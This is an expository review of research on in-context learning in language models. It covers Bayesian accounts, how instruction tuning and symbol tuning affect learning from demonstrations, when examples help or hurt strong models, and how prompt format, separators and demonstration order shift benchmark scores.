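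When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the sum. They then gave both the list and the total weights between 58 and 67. Their answers followed the written counts even when they had miscounted. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the total only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Li and colleagues could see only the commercial models' replies, so these models may have counted in hidden reasoning.

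### Can a freely chosen prior rescue the Bayesian account?

A suitable prior can explain almost any single prediction, including the overconfidence in BayesBench. Suppose a model expects every coin to land heads either 5% or 95% of the time. After 75 heads in 100 flips, it will confidently predict 95%. With a fair coin, though, its prediction would swing between extremes whenever the lead switched between heads and tails, because each extra head multiplies the odds that the coin is the 95% kind by 19, and a lead of two multiplies them by 361. Researchers could check for these swings in single sequences, since averaging across sequences would hide them.

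Falck and colleagues make a similar argument against explaining the results by an unusual prior. After a few coin flips, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was so low that only a strong prior near the right answer could explain it. But after many flips, its uncertainty was higher than that of a learner with an ordinary prior, which contradicts that explanation.

The account becomes harder to refute if the prior may also cover changing coins, unreliable summaries and the layout of the prompt. In the extreme case, the prior covers every possible text. Any language model then follows Bayes' rule automatically, because

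$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt followed by next token})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

and the prior is simply the probability that the model assigns to each text. No experiment could contradict this version, so it explains nothing about how models use examples. The calculation that reconciled label fixation with Bayes' rule has a milder form of the same weakness, because its prior was chosen to fit.

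The Bayesian account is most informative when we know the prior independently. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a small transformer only on flips of coins whose chance of heads was drawn from a flat prior. They then had it generate many long sequences and recorded the share of heads in each. With an empty prompt, the shares closely matched the flat prior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, the shares matched the distribution that Bayes' rule gives, with an average near 0.18. This is stronger evidence than accurate predictions, since different priors can lead to the same prediction. But the result doesn't hold for all small transformers, since those trained on many regression tasks depart from their training prior. The method is also unreliable for language models, because it assumes that generated flips don't drift.

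Bayes' rule correctly predicts that a language model's answer will shift more as contrary examples accumulate, and that a strong prior will slow the shift. It predicts the size of the shift poorly, especially when the model answers without writing out the evidence, because recency and the form of the prompt also affect the answer.

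## Does training a model to follow instructions help or harm its learning from examples?

A model with a strong prior is slower to respond to examples that contradict it, and training after pre-training can strengthen that prior. The effects of instruction tuning matter because most people use instruction-tuned models. PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, allow a fairly clean comparison because each Flan-PaLM model has the same size and pre-training as its PaLM counterpart.

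*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* reports that instruction tuning helped models learn unrelated labels but made them worse at following flipped ones. With the labels "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, PaLM could follow the demonstrations more often than not, but Flan-PaLM could not.

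These results are compatible if tuning strengthens both the prior and the use of demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations have a weight of 4 in the base model and the prior has a weight of 3, so the model follows flipped labels. If tuning raises the demonstrations' weight to 5 and the prior's to 7, the model learns unrelated labels better, because no prior opposes them, but stops following flipped ones. Flan-PaLM was trained on natural labels, so both changes would have improved its training score.

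Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, but it mostly followed flipped labels. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares how often models go along with a statement that contradicts their beliefs. In most cases, base models did so at least as often as their tuned versions, but the tuned Qwen3-8B did so 18.1% more often than its base model.

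### Training on arbitrary labels

Models often don't need the demonstrations in an ordinary instruction-tuning prompt, because they can identify the task from the instruction and labels such as "positive" without checking which label goes with which input. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed the instructions from 22 classification datasets and replaced the labels with random choices from about 30,000 integers, words and strings of characters. Each training prompt held 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. MetaICL had also trained on demonstrations, but with natural labels, so models could still use the labels to identify the task.

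They trained Flan-PaLM models this way for 1,000 to 4,000 steps, then tested them on 11 new datasets with four demonstrations per class. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing would average 42.4%.

| Model | Natural labels, instruction | Natural labels, no instruction | Unrelated labels, instruction | Unrelated labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
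| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The gains from symbol tuning were large with labels unrelated to the task and small or negative with natural labels. The smallest model got worse with natural labels, perhaps because it overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. Before symbol tuning, this model performed at or near chance with unrelated labels, so instruction tuning had not been enough for it to learn these tasks from so few demonstrations.

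Symbol tuning used only text classification, but it also improved accuracy on list transformations, such as removing the last element, by 18.2 points in the smallest model and 3.6 in the largest.

In the flipped-label test, Wei, Hou and colleagues also flipped the test answers, so a higher score means that the model follows the demonstrations. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 points at 8 billion weights, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, returning the models to about the original PaLM's level or above it. But average accuracy was still not significantly better than chance. Symbol tuning therefore made the models rely less on their priors, but they clearly followed the reversed rule on only some of the datasets.

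The choice of training demonstrations also affects how a model learns to use demonstrations. *Contrast Matters* reports that models trained with randomly chosen demonstrations gained little from closely related ones at test time. Models trained only with similar demonstrations did worse on inputs that had no close match.

### How tuning without examples can do damage

Developers often fine-tune a model to do a task without demonstrations in the prompt, because shorter prompts cost less to run. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, worked out how this affects a single linear attention layer that has already learned to solve regression tasks from demonstrations. They fine-tuned the layer on one task, then tested it on that task and on the same task with the sign of its underlying rule flipped.

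The layer's query and key matrices determine how much attention each position gets, and its value matrix determines what information that position passes on. The table applies the formulas to a ten-dimensional task and shows the error beyond label noise, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. "Many" means the limit of unlimited demonstrations.

| Training | No demonstrations, tuned task | Many, tuned task | Many, reversed task |
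|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All attention weights, without demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only, without demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Value matrix only, with and without demonstrations | 0.14 | 0 | 0.02 |

After all its weights are fine-tuned, the layer solves its new task perfectly from the query alone. But when the prompt contains demonstrations, it does no better than always answering zero, even on that task. The fine-tuning never rewarded it for handling longer prompts correctly. Updating only the value matrix avoids most of the damage. In *d* dimensions, the remaining error is 2/(*d* + 4) without demonstrations and 1/(*d* + 4)² with many. Adding demonstrations of the tuned task to the training removes the remaining few-shot error on that task but quadruples it on the reversed one. This resembles what happened to Flan-PaLM, although the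 effect is much smaller.

Real instruction tuning covers many tasks, and some of its prompts include demonstrations, so a partial loss is more plausible than such a complete one. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few of the examples in three instruction datasets required the model to use earlier context. Marking those examples during training improved performance on tasks that depend on context.

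### Eliciting a skill and steering to something new

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish between using demonstrations to elicit a skill the model already has, such as translation, and using them to steer the model towards something it could not have known, such as how a particular user writes emails. This is close to the distinction between task recognition and task learning, but steering also includes tasks with many acceptable answers, where the model has to assign the right probabilities to those answers.

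To measure steering, the researchers assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of these tasks, the demonstrations are one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and the model predicts that person's next answer. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave the tuned versions the best of three prompt layouts.

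Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on steering tasks and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning optimises. On tests of general skills, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

Accuracy understates the difference between base and instruction-tuned models. When Gemma predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy was 42.1% before instruction tuning and 40.4% after, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to a person's actual answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. The tuned model put far too much probability on its wrong answers.

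This kind of overconfidence seems to grow over several stages of training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the gap between a target distribution and what OLMo-2 models produce, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The gap was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

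Sorensen and colleagues' training method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It has only the description to guide its first prediction, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits, then adjusting as it sees more examples. The researchers leave out the description from a fifth of the sequences so that the model has to rely on the examples.

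On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was significantly higher in 3, lower in 2 and about the same in 10, so most of the gain was in how they spread probability across the answers. They were also much better at producing varied answers. Given only a description and 100 attempts, the Spectrum-tuned version of Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid outputs, while the base and instruction-tuned versions each averaged at most 6.2. However, Spectrum-tuned models are only about as good as base models on general skills, so they are generally worse than instruction-tuned models on those skills.

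The same training cut the instruction-tuned models' loss on the new multiple-choice tasks by more than half, to slightly below the base models' level. Like the symbol-tuning results, this suggests that further training can reverse much of the harm.

*Seeing the Unseen* seems to contradict these findings. With 32 demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all detected illicit promotion better than their base versions. But the labels in this task match what a model would already predict, so the task may depend more on eliciting existing knowledge than on steering the model.

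### Training towards one side

Most instruction-tuned models have trained on a mixture of goals, so it is hard to tell what causes the loss of steerability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated one possible cause in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one end, with a separate run for each end of six values.

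The researchers then instructed the models to answer from one side or the other. The prompts described the requested view but contained no demonstrations, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about learning from examples. When the prompt asked for neither view, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became less able to take the opposing side when instructed to, even on topics left out of training.

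Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models failed to recognise the opposing view or recognised it and refused to express it. They described a view and asked the models which of the two options matched it. Recognition declined at about the same rate as steerability, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Refusal accounted for only a small share of the steering failures.

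The recognition scores may overstate how much knowledge the models lost. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both views to the right options, which would happen about a quarter of the time by guessing. The final Llama models scored near zero, as they would if they always picked the trained option regardless of the question. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, at least for a while.

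A few updates on recognition questions restored the ability, raising both recognition and steerability in the Llama models from near zero to over 90%. The models mostly kept their trained default. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

### Do strong models still need examples?

GPT-3 usually did better with demonstrations than without, but newer models may not. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested recent instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems, using demonstrations with worked solutions. The demonstrations seemed to help on GSM8K, a set of school problems. However, the standard scoring script took the last number in a response as the answer, and models without demonstrations often put their answer in a marked box elsewhere. After the researchers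 corrected the script, the models did best with no demonstrations.

The worked solutions had mainly taught the models how to present their answers. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in the solutions with "XXX", the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B barely changed. Better solutions, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, helped little or not at all compared with giving none. Worked solutions did improve the reasoning of weaker or older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B.

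Similar scoring problems affect other comparisons. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that instruction-tuned models matched base models on GSM8K only when they had demonstrations. A scoring script that missed answers in an unexpected format could produce the same pattern. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of reasoning about dates and times, GPT-5-nano scored 76.6% with two demonstrations and 65.8% with eight. But the scores counted missing responses as wrong, and only 412 of 500 responses were available with eight demonstrations, against 478 with two. Among the available responses, accuracy was roughly 80% in both cases.

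Demonstrations can lower a model's score even when the scoring is correct. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, repaired a faulty scoring script and still found that Llama 3.3 70B sorted news articles best without demonstrations. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.91 with no demonstrations, 0.64 with two and 0.78 with eight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 with none, 0.87 with two and 0.55 with eight. The study used only 200 articles and a fixed set of demonstrations for each count, so the choice of demonstrations may explain some of these differences.

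In theory, a few demonstrations can also be worse than none. Before any fine-tuning, the linear layer that Lee and colleagues studied has a larger error on a ten-dimensional task with one to eight noiseless demonstrations than with none, because it has adapted to much longer prompts.

Examples can reduce accuracy even more in models trained to reason at length before answering. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave such models problems similar to the target question, with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models often copied steps from a problem that looked similar but had a different structure, and in other cases they failed to adapt a useful method. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) also reports a steady decline in a distilled reasoning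 model, which was worst when the demonstrations gave answers without reasoning.

The solutions did contain useful information. Wang, Liang and colleagues had models compare the two problems, write down what carried over, and solve the target problem without the original solution in the prompt. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%, although it uses more computation than answering directly.

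Demonstrations may also limit a model's performance by setting an example of how long to reason. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions generally improved a base model's scores on a standard mathematics test. On harder problems, the developers leave out demonstrations so that examples don't set the length of the model's reasoning.

Results from 2026 are mixed, and the smaller gains are mostly in stronger models. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four demonstrations typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification by 1 to 3%, and by nearly 4% on sarcasm, while gains for Qwen3-8B often exceeded 10%. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), two demonstrations helped Gemini 3 Flash on 6 physics tasks and hurt it on 8. In *Absurd World* (2026), demonstrations lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy from 100% to between 88 and 98% on a set of puzzles with altered everyday rules.

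Strong models can still use demonstrations when they need them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures altered to contradict what the models expect to see. Sixteen demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the correct answer, and letting the models reason first did not consistently raise it further. This task is easier than following flipped labels because the picture also supports the correct answer.

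*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested models on content that none could have memorised. The researchers placed fruit names on an invented grid and showed the model a random walk between neighbouring fruits. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration used a different arrangement of fruits, so it could not reveal the arrangement in the query. Even so, demonstrations improved performance in nine models from seven families.

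In three Qwen3 base models, the researchers could recover the grid from the hidden states equally well with or without demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not help the models work out the grid. When the researchers erased the grid information, the probability of the correct answer fell more in prompts with demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations had led the models to use it. Some of the improvement from demonstrations came from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely fruits.

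## How much do the layout and order of the examples change the result?

Changing how a prompt looks can change a model's score even when the meaning stays the same, an effect that researchers call format sensitivity. Here is the film-review prompt, with one demonstration and the query, in three layouts:

```
Review: The cast is superb.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Never dull from start to finish.
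Sentiment:
```

```
REVIEW - The cast is superb. || SENTIMENT - positive
REVIEW - Never dull from start to finish. || SENTIMENT -
```

```
review::The cast is superb. sentiment::positive
review::Never dull from start to finish. sentiment::
```

Changing the layout or order of the examples gives a model a different series of tokens, so its answer can change even though the task is the same and a person would treat the prompts as equivalent.

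### Random layouts for the same demonstrations

To measure the effect of layout, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates different prompt layouts. It keeps the words the same but varies the punctuation after labels like "Review", the characters between fields, the capitalisation, and the numbering of any answer options.

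"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the examples and their order fixed. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, but with LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. Larger models, instruction tuning and additional examples did not remove the effect.

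Sometimes a single change was enough, as in these four tasks:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colon after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Write "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Write "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The first task has four possible labels, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. An accuracy of 4.3% means the layout pushed the model towards wrong answers, perhaps by making it favour a label that was rarely correct. Capital letters lowered accuracy in the third task and raised it in the fourth, so they have no consistent effect.

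Sclar and colleagues also changed the layout twice in a row, one change at a time, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, as we would expect if the three scores came in random order. A user therefore can't count on reaching a good layout through small improvements.

They also compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. In 14% of cases where one model won by at least 2 points with one layout, it lost by at least 2 points with another. They tested GPT-3.5 with 320 layouts per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst layouts, with a maximum of 56. This median isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7.5, because trying more layouts can widen the spread but not narrow it.

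### One character between demonstrations

LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, changing only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. The table shows the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst separator on three multiple-choice tests.

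| Instruction-tuned model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

The effect depends heavily on the test. Qwen2.5's score varied by 23.5 points on MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, but by less than 2 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The larger Llama model was less sensitive than the smaller one on two tests and more sensitive on the third.

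GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 33.0% with "?" as the separator between examples to 78.6% with "@", a spread of 45.6 points. Most of that spread comes from two separators, "?" and ":", and without them it would be 17.6 points. Su and colleagues recommend a line break or "!" because both worked well in the open models, but GPT-4o scored below its average with either one. All five models tested date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

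Su and colleagues say that the right separator can make any model rank first, but their MMLU scores for the three smaller models support a weaker claim. When all three models use the same separator, Qwen2.5 ranks first with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma 2 with the other five. Llama 3.1 8B ranks first only if the models use different separators.

The separator between demonstrations also affects how well a model learns from them. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B classified customers' banking questions using demonstrations with unrelated labels such as "class_00". Its accuracy varied between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations did not remove the difference.

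Su and colleagues propose that a good separator directs attention to the relevant part of the prompt. They tested this on a task where the model looks up a key in a list of examples and returns its value. When the separator was a line break instead of a space, the correct key had a 25% higher attention score relative to the other keys. They calculated these scores by removing tokens and recording the effect on the output, so a higher score means the model relied more on the correct key. A model has to rely on the correct key to answer correctly, so the result doesn't explain why the line break helped.

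Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test. Qwen2.5 improved from 49.7% to 63.9% on MMLU, and Llama 3.1 8B from 29.9% to 57.8% on CommonsenseQA. However, the added line did not reliably make the models less sensitive to the choice of separator. On CommonsenseQA, the spread in accuracy fell from 40 to 18 points in Llama 3.1 70B but rose from 29 to 46 in Llama 3.1 8B.

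### The order of the demonstrations

The order of the demonstrations can change the result even when the layout stays the same. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. The same model could label more than 85% of new reviews correctly with some orders and do little better than guessing with others. Larger models were often less sensitive, but even those with billions of weights depended on the order in some tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

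An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders for the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights had a correlation of only 0.05.

Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, so recency bias probably explains part of the effect. Calibration raised accuracy considerably, but large differences between orders remained.

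Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose an order without additional labelled data. The model reads the demonstrations in each order and continues the text, which produces new reviews in the same style. The researchers pool these reviews and discard the model's labels for them, since those may be wrong. The model then labels the whole pool once with each order. The order's score, GlobalE, is the entropy of these labels, calculated from the share of the pool that received each one. If one order leads the model to call half the reviews positive and another leads it to call 90% positive, their scores are 0.69 and 0.33, so the method ranks the first higher. A second score, LocalE, averages the entropy of the model's probabilities for each review, which gives lower scores to orders that make the model overconfident.

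Choosing orders this way improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across 11 classification tasks. With the largest GPT-2 model, GlobalE raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%, while the best orders in hindsight gave 86.1%. Neither of the scores used to choose orders measures whether the labels are right. GlobalE also favours orders that use each label equally often, so it has the same weakness as batch calibration when one label should be much more common.

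### Reordering demonstrations or replacing them

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of using different ones. They tested 15 models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of demonstrations, each in the same ten orders. This gave 100 scores for each model and dataset, which can be compared across orders of the same set or across sets in the same order.

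Reordering the demonstrations mattered nearly as much as replacing them. The average standard deviation was 1.97 points for reordering and 2.25 for replacing. Replacing them caused only 9% more variation than reordering in classification, but 46% more in tasks with free-form answers, such as mathematics problems. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to the choice of demonstrations (1.98).

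These effects are far smaller than the swings in GPT-2 and GPT-3. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points means the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about 6 points.

The comparison probably understates how much careful selection can achieve, because it did not match the demonstrations to each query. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) chose demonstrations that shared distinctive words with the query. When the prompt had one demonstration, this raised accuracy on banking questions with 77 possible labels by 51.5 points over a random choice.

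A user with labelled data can test several orders and keep the best. Li and colleagues found that in classification, testing 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order they knew of, and that about 250 labelled examples were enough for the test. But when the standard deviation across orders is 2 points, the best of 100 orders would beat an average one by only about 5 points. The user also has to choose again for each task, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another.

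### When there are hundreds of demonstrations

Order matters less in classification when the prompt is very long. Bertsch and colleagues found that, on every dataset they tested, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10. The choice of demonstrations also mattered less. On the banking questions, the advantage of choosing similar demonstrations shrank from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500.

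However, a random shuffle of 1,000 examples is unlikely to produce an extreme order, such as one sorted by label. Bertsch and colleagues found that sorting 1,169 examples this way lowered a Llama 2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels. They suggest that each example is more useful when examples with other labels are nearby. Recency bias may also contribute to the drop, because the sorted prompt ends with about eight examples of the same label.

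Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, put up to 128 worked solutions in a prompt and measured accuracy under five random orders. As the number of examples grew, accuracy varied more between orders on mathematics and detective stories but stayed stable on classification. Five orders give only a rough estimate of the variation, but the trend reappeared with a second sample of examples.

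Chung and colleagues suggest that the model learns a procedure from the solutions in the prompt as it reads them, so their order matters. They tested this by arranging the solutions so that the subject changed gradually from one to the next, which raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations. Choosing the problems most similar to the query helps in classification, but it made results worse here because problems that look alike can need different methods.

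### Is the scoring at fault?

Some of the apparent sensitivity may come from scoring that misses correct answers in an unexpected form, as it did in the tests of worked solutions on GSM8K. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in instruction wording and in details such as whether options were labeled with letters or numbers, but the experiment did not vary any demonstrations.

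Multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities of the options instead of having the model write an answer. With this scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them for correctness, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring rules already recognise equivalent answers, accuracy varied little between templates with either method.

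Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge. The template hardly changed the averages, but it did affect many individual answers. Only 73% of the questions got consistently right or consistently wrong answers under all 12 templates, and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52%.

The objection applies only partly to experiments with demonstrations. Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the output had to begin with the correct answer, compared with 11% when the most probable valid option was taken as the answer. Strict matching therefore accounts for many of the large changes but not all. Hua and colleagues found that comparing the options' probabilities can also mislead, because a model may prefer to begin its answer with other words. This should be less of a problem after demonstrations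 that each end in a bare label.

The way answers were scored is even less likely to explain the effects of order. Lu and colleagues considered only the valid labels, and Bertsch and colleagues prevented the models from writing anything else in their classification tests, so no answer was unreadable. Unreadable answers may account for part of GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread, however, because Su and colleagues had to extract its answers from text and wrote their own extraction rule after the standard one failed.

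Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured unreadable answers directly. Four instruction-tuned models answered questions from seven tests under five sets of output instructions, producing 140,000 outputs. Again, the experiment did not vary any demonstrations. One set of instructions asked for the answer alone, for example, and another asked for JSON, a data format for computer programs. The index for a model and test is

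$$\text{FSI} = \max_f A_f - \min_f A_f$$

where *A*<sub>f</sub> is the accuracy under instructions *f*. A second index applies the same formula to the share of outputs from which a program could extract an answer.

| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

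The two ranges rise and fall together. When Phi-4 was instructed to output plain JSON without code block markers, 85.3% of its outputs began with them anyway. Only 2.8% of its outputs were readable, and its accuracy was 0.7%.

Some of this link is automatic, because every unreadable answer counted as wrong. Mehta also limited outputs to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a code block and even less for the reasoning that one version asked for before the answer. A higher limit might have made many more answers readable. The results support the view that large score drops often come from unreadable answers, but those answers are still failures for anyone whose software needs valid JSON.

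### Stable averages and unstable answers

Averages can also hide changes in both directions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question. They did not change the question's layout or use demonstrations, so their results are only indirect evidence about format. They estimated the probability of a correct answer to each question from 20 attempts with the irrelevant text and 20 without it, then calculated

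$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change in that probability for question *i*. If one question goes from 90% to 60% and another from 40% to 70%, average accuracy stays the same but the instability is 30 points. The table shows results on GPQA, in points. For instability and the worst tenth of questions, the researchers subtracted the amount they would expect from chance.

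| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Average drop in the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

A language model graded the answers, so rigid matching is unlikely to have caused the instability. The affected questions differed from model to model, and on another test, MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models was zero. The models in the table used little or no reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it. Hua and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds better for average scores than for individual answers.

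Answers may change because prompts with the same meaning move apart inside the network. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested this on models of up to 4 billion weights, using 12 templates for the same questions. If *h* is the hidden state for one version of a prompt and Δ*h* is its difference from the hidden state for another, then approximately

$$|\Delta \log p| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

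where *p* is the probability of the correct next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance ‖Δ*h*‖ grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the limit on the right-hand side grew with it. An image classifier, in contrast, mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to match at one layer, the model became less sensitive.

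But the actual change can be small even when the limit is high. Hidden states also tend to get larger from layer to layer, so some of the growing distance may have little effect on the answer.

### Does training on many formats help?

If models are sensitive to formats that are rare in their training data, training them on more varied formats should help. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. They then fine-tuned GLM4 and Llama 3.1 models on some of the questions and tested the models on others.

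Training on all four formats raised the share of questions that GLM4-9B answered correctly in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions often gave most of the benefit, while additional multiple-choice training gave little. The model still failed at least one format on about 80% of the questions. Some of these failures reflect the difficulty of the format as well as the model's sensitivity to format, because a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and almost never on an open-ended one.

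The improvement also partly reflects better answers overall. The share of all questions that the model answered correctly in all four formats rose by 62% in relative terms. Among questions it could answer in at least one format, that share rose by 35%, so the number of such questions must have grown by about a fifth.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four models on several phrasings of each instruction. Training on more phrasings raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce how much the result for a single example depended on the phrasing. Sadrieh attributes this to conflicts between the phrasings during training. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings produced updates in opposite directions, which partly cancelled out.

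One of Sadrieh's remedies drops the smallest changes, finds the direction that most of the rest share, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three phrasings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1 to a weight, and all three are large enough to keep. Ordinary training would average all three to get +1.33, while this method would average only +3 and +2 to get +2.5. In models where all the weights were trainable, this method and a similar one nearly halved the variation for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

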